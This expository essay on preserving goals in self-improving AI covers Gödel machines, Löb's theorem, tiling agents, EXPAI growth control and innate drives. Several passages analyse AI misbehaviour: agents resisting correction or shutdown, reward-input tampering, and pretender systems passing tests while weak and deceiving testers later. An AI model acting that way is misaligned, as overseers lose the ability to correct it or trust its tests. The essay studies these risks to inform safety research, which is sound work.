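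The creator specifies the goals but gives up direct command. The system will obey later commands only if obeying serves one of its goals. A creator who wants to correct the system while it runs would need to put something like "accept corrections from this person" into the protected part at the start, because nobody can add it later by asking. The creator might still be able to switch the machine off and edit the seed by hand, but Nivel and colleagues wanted a system that could work for long periods without its designers.

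Even with a fixed list of goals, AERA may redefine how it fulfils its mission, and when computing time runs short it may postpone or drop some top-level goals in favour of more urgent ones. The creator therefore has to get the priorities right as well as the goals.

A software lock blocks only changes made through the software. Everitt and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. A system could also leave its own protected core intact and build a second machine that lacks one. The lock was probably enough for S1, which could only talk and move virtual objects. Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding a way to modify itself, so they consider it safer to build one that has no incentive to.

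### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who later worked on AERA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. The creator also supplies axioms, which are statements that a proof may take for granted. They cover:

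- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the rewards and the costs of computing and acting;
- whatever the creator knows about the environment;
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
- the machine's initial state, including its own code;
- the utility function.

A typical utility function is

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

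where *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the average over whatever may happen. Time spent searching for proofs counts against the machine if it delays or reduces the rewards.

The proof searcher tries short programs that write proofs. It gives each program *w* a probability P(*w*), usually higher for shorter programs, and works in phases. In phase *i*, every program with a probability of at least 2^(−*i*) runs for up to 2^*i* × P(*w*) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Every program eventually runs, and the more probable ones get more time. A program can lengthen its proof only with an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines or a direct reading of the machine's memory, so it cannot add a false step.

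Each of these programs can also write a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*. The searcher is looking for a proof that

*u*(run *switchprog* at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep searching at time *t*₁).

When it finds one, the machine checks that *t*₁ has not yet passed, waits until *t*₁, and then hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The test is demanding because the right-hand side, the value of continuing to search, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but this is relative to the axioms, utility function and searcher the machine starts with, and it assumes that the axioms don't contradict each other.

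In one of his examples, a machine with a life of 100 years considers spending ten of them building faster hardware. Suppose it now receives one unit of reward a year, would receive nothing while building, and would receive *f* units a year afterwards. Carrying on yields 100 units and building yields 90*f*, so building is better if *f* is more than about 1.11. The machine only has to prove that *f* is above that figure, not work out its exact value.

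The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. It might adopt a shorter formula that gives the same values and runs faster. This proof requirement protects the creator's goal without making the utility function unchangeable. It also covers later rewrites, because the machine must consider their effects on expected reward before it makes the first one.

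A Gödel machine has to ignore even a very good change to itself if it cannot prove that the change is an improvement. Its axioms may be too weak for a proof, or the proof may take longer to find than the machine has left to run. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts on proofs will often want a successor that also acts on proofs. To approve it, the agent needs a reason to think that whatever the successor proves will be true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits the agent's ability to justify that belief.

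Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". We would like T to prove □P → P for every sentence P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it proves P. The proof has five steps and begins by assuming that T proves □P → P.

1. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, we construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P".
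2. If T proves S, it also proves □S, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. S and □S together give P. We can carry out this reasoning within T, so T proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □S → P.
4. That is exactly what S means, so T proves S.
5. T therefore proves □S as well, and step 3 then gives P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If T proved that all its theorems are true, it would prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove every sentence. People may have good reasons to trust T, but they cannot get a general guarantee from T itself.

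*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post from May 2025, applies Löb's theorem to a program X that is offered either chocolate or a replacement program. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good replacements. X accepts a replacement Y when it finds a proof in a formal theory T that Y is good. To prove that X is good, T would have to prove, for every Y, that if T proves Y good then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every Y good, including one that refuses chocolate. But T can also prove that this Y is not good, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, it cannot prove X good, and X must reject even an exact copy of itself.

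An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. An agent that reasons with T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain ends. A creator who starts with T₁₀₀ gets a hundred generations of successors. The creator could also start with a theory that combines all the numbered ones, but the first successor would have to use one of them, so the number of remaining generations would still be finite. A seed meant to rewrite itself indefinitely would run out of approved successors.

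The obstacle matters less for narrow changes. Schmidhuber expects it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, and such a proof might not need a general statement about all future proofs. An agent that could foresee everything its successor would do could also check each action separately. But a more capable successor will do things the agent cannot foresee, just as a weaker chess player cannot predict all of AlphaZero's moves. The agent therefore has to judge how the successor reasons.

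### Tiling agents

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve successors built much like themselves. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also required that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance what it will do, which is harder than approving one whose actions are already known.

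There are several partial repairs. The post about the chocolate program attributes the failure to requiring one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, however long, are trustworthy. It proposes proving a more limited claim about what happens each time a new successor appears. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* avoids infinite sets. It cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and proposes a logical theory for a finite universe that is consistent and complete, so it settles every question it can express. In principle, one can decide questions about a finite world by checking every case, but the universe could have up to 2^(10¹²⁰) possible states, too many for any computer inside it to list.

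The more popular solution is to stop requiring certainty. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, so an agent might be 99 percent confident in its successor's conclusions without proving them all. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a research plan on tiling, gave this as a reason for losing interest in the logical approach, since the probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. But Armstrong showed only that this obstacle was absent, which left open whether such agents would keep their properties.

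Demski and colleagues give some first results using updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. They assume that the agent's success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan without it. For example, instead of rewiring its own circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then behave as the rewired robot would have. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

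Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. Nobody could compute such a table for a powerful agent, and if the first version has already made every decision, there is no later judgement for it to trust. A more realistic agent decides what to do as each situation comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If *q* is the probability that its other choice is red, red is worth 5*q* and green 10(1 − *q*), so it will choose red whenever *q* is above two-thirds. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself into one that coordinates better.

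To get a tiling result for this agent, Demski and colleagues assume that it does not face such traps and that each self-modification changes its response to only one situation. They also assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose. They acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

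*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up paper, relaxes the assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, a self-modification can seem better than the best alternative by at most the same ε. The paper also describes conditions under which the average error of an agent that learns from repeated decisions tends to zero.

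But the average can fall towards zero even if the errors never stop. Suppose an agent makes a serious error at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million steps it has made only seven errors, and the average is still falling. That would be an excellent record if the agent could recover from each error, but if one of them replaced its goal, its later learning would serve the new goal. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it will not have seen all the consequences.

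### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent foresees how a change to itself would affect its behaviour and judges this by its present goal, so it needs neither a lock nor a proof to keep that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, and concluded that it would not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement and show that however a realistic agent chooses between equally good options, its later versions continue to do as well as possible by the original utility function.

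The first version chooses the successor it expects to score best under the original function. A successor that would act badly after some possible observation has a lower expected score than one that would act well, so the first version would not choose it. The second version therefore also acts as well as possible by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. The successors never need weaker theories, because each agent in this model can calculate the exact expected score of every possible successor. A real agent that could do this would have little need for proofs about its successors.

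The agent can still rewrite itself in useful ways, such as to run faster while behaving the same. Its creator does not need to add a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty would discourage good changes as well as bad ones.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. Suppose instead that a chess agent can install an upgrade with uncertain results. In this example, which uses invented figures, its play is worth 6 in total without the upgrade and 9 if the upgrade works. But there is a 50 percent chance that the upgrade will also replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. The agent would then play aimlessly, which is worth 0.5 by the old function and 10 by the new one.

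| Agent | Value of leaving the code alone | Value of installing the upgrade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 | Keeps its utility function |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 | Risks the swap |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it counts the accident as a gain, while the realistic agent counts it as a loss and does not change its code.

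But the realistic agent would accept a smaller risk. If *p* is the chance of losing its goal, the upgrade is worth 9(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*, which is more than 6 whenever *p* is below about 35 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, the upgrade is worth 7.3, so the agent installs it. After five independent upgrades, each with that risk, the original goal would have only a 33 percent chance of surviving. So an agent can value its goal and understand the danger, yet still risk losing the goal if the expected gain is large enough. Its creator might have preferred to keep the goal and forgo the improvement in chess.

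### When the concepts in a goal change

A goal's wording can stay the same while the system's model of the world changes, and the goal may then have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its creator defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the agent could no longer apply the definition.

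De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. For each state *s* in the new model, the agent estimates the probability that it corresponds to each state *o* in the old one, and averages the old utilities:

U_new(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*).

To find these probabilities, a program looks for the translation that best lets each model imitate the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting the effect in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations.

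He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched the ends and the places beside them with their counterparts in the new corridor, and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

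The translation looks less natural with a slightly different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left, the same figures would give the fourth place in the new corridor a utility of 1 and the third only 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if its creator wanted it next to the right-hand end, but wrong if its creator wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, and the utility function doesn't record which one mattered.

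De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation is impractical for large models. He suggests that a creator could describe many possible models in advance and have the goal translated into all of them before switching the agent on. This would help if those models included the concepts the agent later developed, but an open-ended system is supposed to develop concepts its creator has not thought of.

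One reply is that people go through such crises without losing their aims. People still wanted warm rooms after physicists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid, and a machine could likewise keep an everyday concept wherever it still works. This is reassuring for concepts like warmth, which people can recognise in many ways, but less so for harm or consent, where people already disagree about unusual cases and a growing system may produce many more of them.

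A creator could also define the goal in terms of the system's raw inputs, which keep the same form whatever the system believes. AIXI does this by maximising the numbers in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because creators care about what happens in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that.

### Learned parts that feed a protected goal

Locking the goal also doesn't protect the parts of the system that supply it with information. Suppose a hospital system has a locked goal of making as many patients healthy as possible, and a neural network that the system trained decides who counts as healthy. If the network later learns from records that label everyone sent home as healthy, the system may start sending people home too early. The goal's code would be unchanged, but the system would be acting on a different meaning of "healthy".

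The creator could lock the network too, but then the system could not correct the network's mistakes or learn to recognise new diseases. S1 avoided this problem because one of its goals depended on simple events, such as the interviewer saying "thank you". But such a goal is crude, and a more capable system might meet it by getting people to say the words without pleasing them. A compromise is to let the network change but test each new version on cases that people have judged. The creator must then keep supplying judgements during growth, so the goal is no longer fixed entirely in advance.

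The agent may also interfere with the signal. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out a realistic chess agent altering the game program to report wins that never happened. The agent's utility function would stay the same, but its input would be false. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of memory read 11, on the assumption that only outside inputs can change those bits. A Gödel machine that gained control of the input might prove that it should send itself 11 for the rest of its life. The proof could be valid, because the axioms define success by those bits.

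### Proofs about a real machine

A proof applies to a real machine only if the axioms describe that machine correctly. Schmidhuber's hardware axioms specify how the memory changes from one step to the next, but a stray particle can flip a bit in a real computer. He accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests proving that statements hold with a certain probability. This helps with faults the creator has thought of. The environment axioms also limit which worlds the machine's proofs allow for. If the real world is not one of them, the machine may prove that a rewrite is useful when it is not.

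The proofs can still be valuable. They rule out mistakes in reasoning and give the creator a list of assumptions that engineers can examine one at a time, which a general impression that the system is safe does not provide. But a growing system will move into new surroundings and may build itself new hardware, as in the example of the 100-year machine, so people would have to keep checking the assumptions.

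### Mistakes that last

If any of these designs works, it will preserve a badly chosen goal just as it would a good one. A realistic agent would resist correction, and a Gödel machine would accept a corrected utility function only if it could prove that the change served the original one. People often discover that they asked for the wrong thing only when they see the result, so waiting to start the system until the goals are right may not be enough.

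A better answer is to write the creator's uncertainty into the goal. The fixed utility function could reward the agent for doing whatever the creator turns out to want. The agent could then learn more about the creator's wishes by updating its beliefs, without changing its utility function, so even a realistic agent would have no reason to stop learning.

Suppose a gardening robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its creator wants the lawn watered and a 40 percent chance that they want it left dry. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the robot asks. If it is 95 percent sure, guessing is worth 0.95, so it doesn't ask. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if the robot is confident because it has misunderstood its creator, it won't ask the question that would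 have revealed the mistake.

The fixed function also has to define who the creator is and what counts as evidence of the creator's wishes. An error in those definitions would last as long as any other error in the function. For instance, if the function relied on whatever the creator said most recently, the robot could score well by persuading its creator to want something easy.

### Whether fixed goals allow open-ended growth

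A system with a fixed goal, such as the paperclip maximiser, can still be open-ended in what it makes, but fixing the goal doesn't guarantee that it will keep making new things.

Fixing the goals first may even end growth. Schmidhuber observes that in some environments the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine there may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because running it takes time. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar risk for realistic agents. Exploring usually lowers the expected score, so an agent designed to explore may rewrite itself to stop exploring, and may then be stuck with false beliefs about the world.

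A creator can try to choose a fixed goal that always calls for something new. Everitt and colleagues mention knowledge-seeking agents, whose utility function in their version is

*u*(*h*) = 1 − ρ(*h*),

where *h* is everything that has happened to the agent so far and ρ(*h*) is the probability the agent assigned to it. The agent does better when it experiences things it thought unlikely. But by this formula it could also sit and watch television noise. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin flips has a probability of 2^(−1,000), so *u* is almost exactly 1 although there is nothing to learn from it. The creator would know the agent's goal for certain, yet would know very little about what it might do to people in search of surprises.

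The creator could instead fix only some limits and let the goals form within them. Such a system might meet Weinbaum and Veitas's stricter standard of open-endedness and still give its creator some protection. A limit like "do not harm people" would need translating whenever the system's concepts changed, and the translation would be ambiguous in the same way as in de Blanc's corridor. A cap on the system's electricity use is easier to define and to enforce from outside, but it doesn't restrict what the system does with that electricity.

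## Guiding growth by teaching and testing

Fixing a system's goals in advance works only if the creator writes the right goals. Growth control assumes that the creator will get something wrong, and puts most of the effort into the system's upbringing. It guides the system's development by choosing what to teach it, in what order, and which tests it must pass before going on. Turing's child machine also had a teacher, but he expected the experimenter to replace a poor pupil with a better design. Growth control concerns a single system that learns and changes itself throughout its life. One advocate is Bas Steunebrink, who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. According to *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), his approach gives teachers more responsibility than programmers for making an AI benevolent.

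### Experience-based AI

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) propose a class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI. Schmidhuber had invented the Gödel machine, which relies on proof, but EXPAI does not use proof as its only foundation. One reason they give is Löb's theorem. They also argue that axioms about the real world will always be incomplete, and that research on proofs does little to explain how a system finds good changes in the first place.

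An EXPAI system keeps its knowledge in "granules", small models that work forwards to predictions and backwards from goals, like the models in AERA. The system modifies itself by adding and deleting whole granules, and each change must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible.

People set the system's top-level goals, called drives, and its constraints, which describe states it must avoid. They can revise both while it runs, so a mistake in the seed need not be permanent. The system cannot change its controller, the fixed procedure that uses granules to get from goals to actions. Before committing to a subgoal, it simulates the effects and checks them against the constraints. It also needs a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date. Otherwise, it could avoid noticing a broken constraint by not looking for one.

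A robot that brings drinks to the residents of a care home might have a constraint against waking anyone. If it takes tea into a room and the resident unexpectedly wakes up, the robot adds two granules as possible explanations. One predicts that sleepers will wake when the robot brings tea, and the other that they will wake when the door opens quickly. Both start with very low confidence, so the controller lets them make predictions but not influence actions.

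The robot could rate them with AERA's formula, which divides the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions plus one. Over the next nine visits with tea, it happens to open the door quickly four times, and the resident wakes only on those four visits. The tea granule has been right four times out of nine and scores 4/10, or 0.4. The door granule has been right all four times and scores 4/5, or 0.8. If 0.8 is enough to guide action, the robot will foresee that a quick entrance would break the constraint and open the door slowly. The tea granule never affects its behaviour, and the system deletes it when memory runs short.

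Suppose someone then oils the noisy hinge, and the robot sees a nurse open the door quickly without waking the resident. The door granule's score drops to 4/6, or 0.67, and the granule stops guiding the robot.

Steunebrink and colleagues consider such additions safe without a proof, because granules are small, start with low confidence and record patterns that the system has observed. But a new warning also starts with low confidence, so the robot woke the resident four more times before it acted on the right explanation. That delay may be acceptable when a mistake interrupts a nap, but not when it gives someone a fatal dose of medicine. And once the robot opens doors slowly, its visits no longer test the granule. Without the nurse, it might never have found out about the hinge. EXPAI partly remedies this with curiosity, which AERA lacked. The system can run small experiments of its own to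 test doubtful granules, as long as the experiments don't conflict with the goals people have given it.

Accurate predictions also don't make a granule harmless. One that predicts that office workers will tell their passwords to anyone claiming to be from IT could gain high confidence by being right. Steunebrink and colleagues recognise this problem. They distinguish changes that damage existing knowledge from changes that lead to forbidden acts, and rely on teaching and testing to prevent those acts.

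Many current coding agents also favour changes that score well on benchmarks, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues note in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). Each change is usually much larger than a granule, and a benchmark covers far less than the events of a working life.

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that EXPAI would improve itself recursively, because better knowledge helps it gather better experience, assuming the world has regularities and is not too deceptive. But the procedures for adding, deleting and compressing granules stay fixed, so an EXPAI system can change less of how it improves itself than a hyperagent can. This makes it easier to control but may also limit its growth.

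### Lessons, tests and values

Under the proposed "Test Theory," lessons would alternate with tests. Each test has an agent, a task with goals and constraints, some pressure, a person who judges the result, and consequences. The judge may deploy the system, send it back to earlier lessons, or scrap it. If a test reveals that the goals or constraints were wrong, people revise them.

Steunebrink and colleagues want the tests to measure understanding as well as correct answers. An agent that can only say yes or no when it sees a picture of an upturned table shows very little understanding. An agent that explains that the object would serve as a table if someone turned it over understands more, and one that climbs on a table to reach something high has worked out a new use for it. Similarly, an agent that can recite a rule against deception may not see that a misleading silence breaks the rule.

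Testers put the agent under pressure by giving it a task it can barely complete without breaking a constraint. For example, a hospital robot might have to deliver urgent medicine through a crowded corridor, and the judge would learn whether it gives up speed or safety first. Testers begin with situations in which failure would do little harm. They also add interference, such as noise or a shortage of computing power, and watch how performance changes. A gradual decline gives people some warning. An agent that fails suddenly can still earn trust if it reports beforehand that it is becoming less confident it can meet the requirements.

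After enough teaching and testing, a constraint is supposed to become a value. Steunebrink's *About Understanding and Values* describes a "sensitivity period" early in life, when the system is open to new constraints. It can't delete them, and at first it hardly understands them. As it learns how they relate to events and to its own actions, this knowledge becomes connected with everything else it knows. Changing that knowledge would then create contradictions, so it becomes stable. The system should eventually protect its values from other agents, physical damage and changes it makes to itself.

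In a January 2017 talk, Steunebrink argued that anyone who controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful, so once an AI has outgrown people, only the AI can keep its behaviour within limits. Its values therefore have to settle before what he called the "deadline of control", when it becomes able to stop someone, by force or persuasion, from pressing the off switch.

Under this plan, people give up some power to correct the system in return for values that last. Steunebrink wants a mature system to keep its values even when people ask it to violate them. That would thwart a malicious owner, but also a teacher who had discovered a mistake in the lessons. As with AERA's protected core, people can keep correcting the system only if its values include accepting corrections.

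It is also uncertain whether values would settle in this way. A consistent set of beliefs can be wrong and still be hard to change, because new beliefs would contradict it. A system could also understand a value thoroughly without caring about it. Steunebrink says that understanding is not enough and that something must compel the agent to act on its values. An unchangeable controller and constraints the agent can't delete are meant to do this, but Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming can't prevent a system from bypassing its drives by operating on its own hardware. They hope the tests would reveal whether the system had come to value its drives.

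AERA is the only implementation that Steunebrink names. Its prototype, S1, conducted interviews that are evidence this way of learning can work, but they did not test whether S1 could learn ethical constraints and keep to them under pressure. The 2016 paper reports no new experiments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, funded the project with a recommended grant of $196,650, and the researchers promised a widely applicable method of growth control. According to Kumar, in October 2016 they had an unpublished set of requirements for teaching values and had tried out parts of the idea on conference audiences. The key papers that Thórisson lists from 2019 to 2024 develop the learning side of the programme, covering cumulative learning, causes, explanation and meaning, while the teaching of values remains a plan.

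### Starting with a weak system

To guide a system's growth, its creators need enough time to teach it. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that they will have it, because any practical general intelligence must start in a relatively harmless, baby-like state. It would have no experience and only the resources people gave it. It could not charm its guards into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was, and people could easily notice if it began to acquire resources or dangerous skills. They could also withhold whatever might set off rapid growth, such as internet access for a system that can read.

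Bieger and colleagues point out that even in the boldest predictions, an AI doesn't go from fairly harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people will have an opportunity to intervene. This is a good reason to build in pauses, because without them twenty one-hour steps would be over in less than a day, and people might not recognise the dangerous step when it came.

They also doubt that a grown AI would attack people. It might be too busy with other goals, or regard people as useful partners. It would know that an attack could fail, and it couldn't rule out that a more powerful AI was waiting. Like Shulman's argument about cooperation, the point about failure explains restraint only while the AI is unsure of winning.

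Their view that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned fits a seed like AERA's fairly well, but it fits a system built around a large language model poorly, because the model has learned from texts about deception, war and computer crime before the creator's first lesson. The creator of such a system can't assume that it starts out harmless.

### What a seed can point to

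How a system responds to teaching depends partly on its seed. A creator might like to write "care about people" into the seed, to take effect once the system learns what people are. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that even the human genome can't directly encode a value like this.

Turner considers an AI whose creator wants it to value trees. Training may well give the AI a concept of a tree, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will hold the concept or in what form. The creator therefore can't write code before training that reads how many trees the AI believes there are. Similarly, a genome can't wire fear to the thought of death, because the neurons that will represent death aren't in a predictable place. But the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place, so the genome can wire reactions to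 sensory input. A simple circuit attached to those cells could detect a cute face and trigger a reward.

The brains of people born blind organise their functions very differently, which counts against a possible reply that concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in people born blind, yet they care about other people too. Turner at first gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts. He later raised his estimate to 8 percent and then lowered it to 3 percent.

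If he is right, human values come from fairly simple rewards and learning rules combined with experience. A creator then can't write mature values directly into a seed that hasn't formed its concepts yet, but may not need to, because evolution didn't write them into humans either. Thórisson reached a related limit from engineering in 2020, when he proposed that a seed can support general learning if it refers to variables the system can observe from birth, and if new things share some observable or inferred features with what the system already knows.

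### Innate drives in a brain that learns

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, describes in more detail what the genome contributes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain. Byrnes thinks it starts with random contents and learns everything during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate reactions and sends the signals that train the rest. This steering happens within one brain, unlike a creator's steering of a system from outside.

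A brainstem circuit in mice makes the animal run when a dark shape expands overhead, and it doesn't need a concept of a bird to do this. Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning algorithms but different rewards, such as one that makes squirrels want to bury nuts and one that makes people want social status.

He thinks a general intelligence needs some drives to develop at all. These probably include curiosity and something to direct it, because otherwise the system might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. But he doesn't think it needs the drives behind compassion, guilt or fairness. His evidence includes high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could understand science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. On this view, a machine will lack human social instincts unless its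 creator finds out how they work and installs them.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes reverse-engineering human social instincts for use in AI. Nobody knows how to do this yet. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says he has no good answers about which reward function would produce a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge. He is optimistic that answers exist, but expects them to be far more complicated than any he has seen.

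Innate rewards might still be short enough to write down. In a discussion of *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of views like Turner's, one commenter guessed that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If a machine were similar, its creator would write perhaps a thousandth of the final description, or much less, and experience would supply the rest.

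### Imprinting and bodily signals

Others think the genome can influence learned concepts more than Turner allows. One commenter on his post gives the example of imprinting, in which a young chick learns to follow its parent. An innate circuit detects a crude cue, such as a large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. The learning part of the brain then forms a detailed concept of that object, and that concept gradually takes over from the crude detector. In this way, the genome can connect a reaction to a learned concept without specifying where the brain will store it. But a chick that sees a person or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead.

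Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the senses detect directly. He couldn't think of a plausible crude signal for something as abstract as being cheated, although people reliably want to punish cheats.

A later reviewer called the post influential but confused. The reviewer argued that evolution built circuits for hunger, fear and mating before it added the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for instance, activates the old fear circuits. The genome could then influence what the thought leads to without specifying where in the brain it is. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

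Creators would use simple signals and choose the early surroundings carefully under either account, so they don't have to wait for biologists to settle which is right. If a crude detector for people triggers a protective drive, the creator has to make sure the system meets people rather than mannequins or cartoon characters while the concept is forming.

A creator also has options that a genome lacks. The creator can wait until a concept forms during learning, then look for it in the network and attach a reward to it. A creator who starts with a language model can refer to a concept by its English name, though the model may understand the word differently. Either link would need maintaining as the system learned. A reader of Byrnes's post observed that parents' innate responses must keep up as their child grows, and that detectors in a fast-learning AI would likewise lose accuracy unless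 they were updated as its concepts changed. De Blanc tried to solve a similar problem by translating a utility function, but here the creator could check each translation while the system was growing.

### How far the comparison with children holds

Kumar compares EXPAI with a child who, given a stable and healthy childhood, learns values from examples and from trial and error. But human children have social drives much like their teachers', and a child usually minds when a parent disapproves. If Byrnes is right, a machine without such drives might learn from scolding only which actions make people angry. Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge this difference, writing that growers can't assume "the presence of a functioning brain" ready to adopt values, as schoolteachers can, and have to develop the brain, the tests and the values together.

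Children also stay weaker than their parents for years, and grow up to be about as powerful as the people around them. A successful seed could become far more powerful than its teachers, who would have to judge how it will behave when strong from how it behaved when weak. A weak pupil may behave well only because bad behaviour leads to correction.

Running many tests doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half the pupils have good values and the other half are pretenders, who behave well only while they are weak. If both kinds pass each test 99 percent of the time, a pupil that passes 100 independent tests is still equally likely to be either kind. If the pretenders pass only 95 percent of the time, 100 passes raise the chance of good values to about 98 percent. So the creator needs tests that pretenders are more likely to fail than pupils with good values are, and pressure tests are an attempt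 at this.

Steunebrink and colleagues also want to test the system before it can deceive. Early results are more trustworthy, but they come from a system without the abilities that would make bad values dangerous. Once the system has those abilities, it may see through the tests. Testing often would help, since the system would have to become a skilled deceiver between tests to escape detection, and its first attempts would probably be clumsy. But deception isn't the only risk, since an AI like Shulman's might stop cooperating once it could win a conflict.

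Small declines in safety can also add up. If a creator accepts each new version that refuses harmful requests at least 99 percent as often as the version before, the refusal rate could fall to 37 percent of the original after 100 versions. The creator can prevent this by comparing every version with the first one and keeping the old tests in use. Granules that are harmless alone but harmful together are harder to deal with. A thousand granules form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger combinations. The coding agent that became more dangerous when it revised its workflow had the same kind of problem.

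Deleting a granule may not undo its effects, either. The system may have built other granules from experiences that the first one led to, and nobody can take back an email the system has already sent. A creator who saves complete versions of the system can at least restore its earlier knowledge. Large rewrites have the same problems and are harder to inspect, so small steps are still an improvement.

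### Limits on exploration

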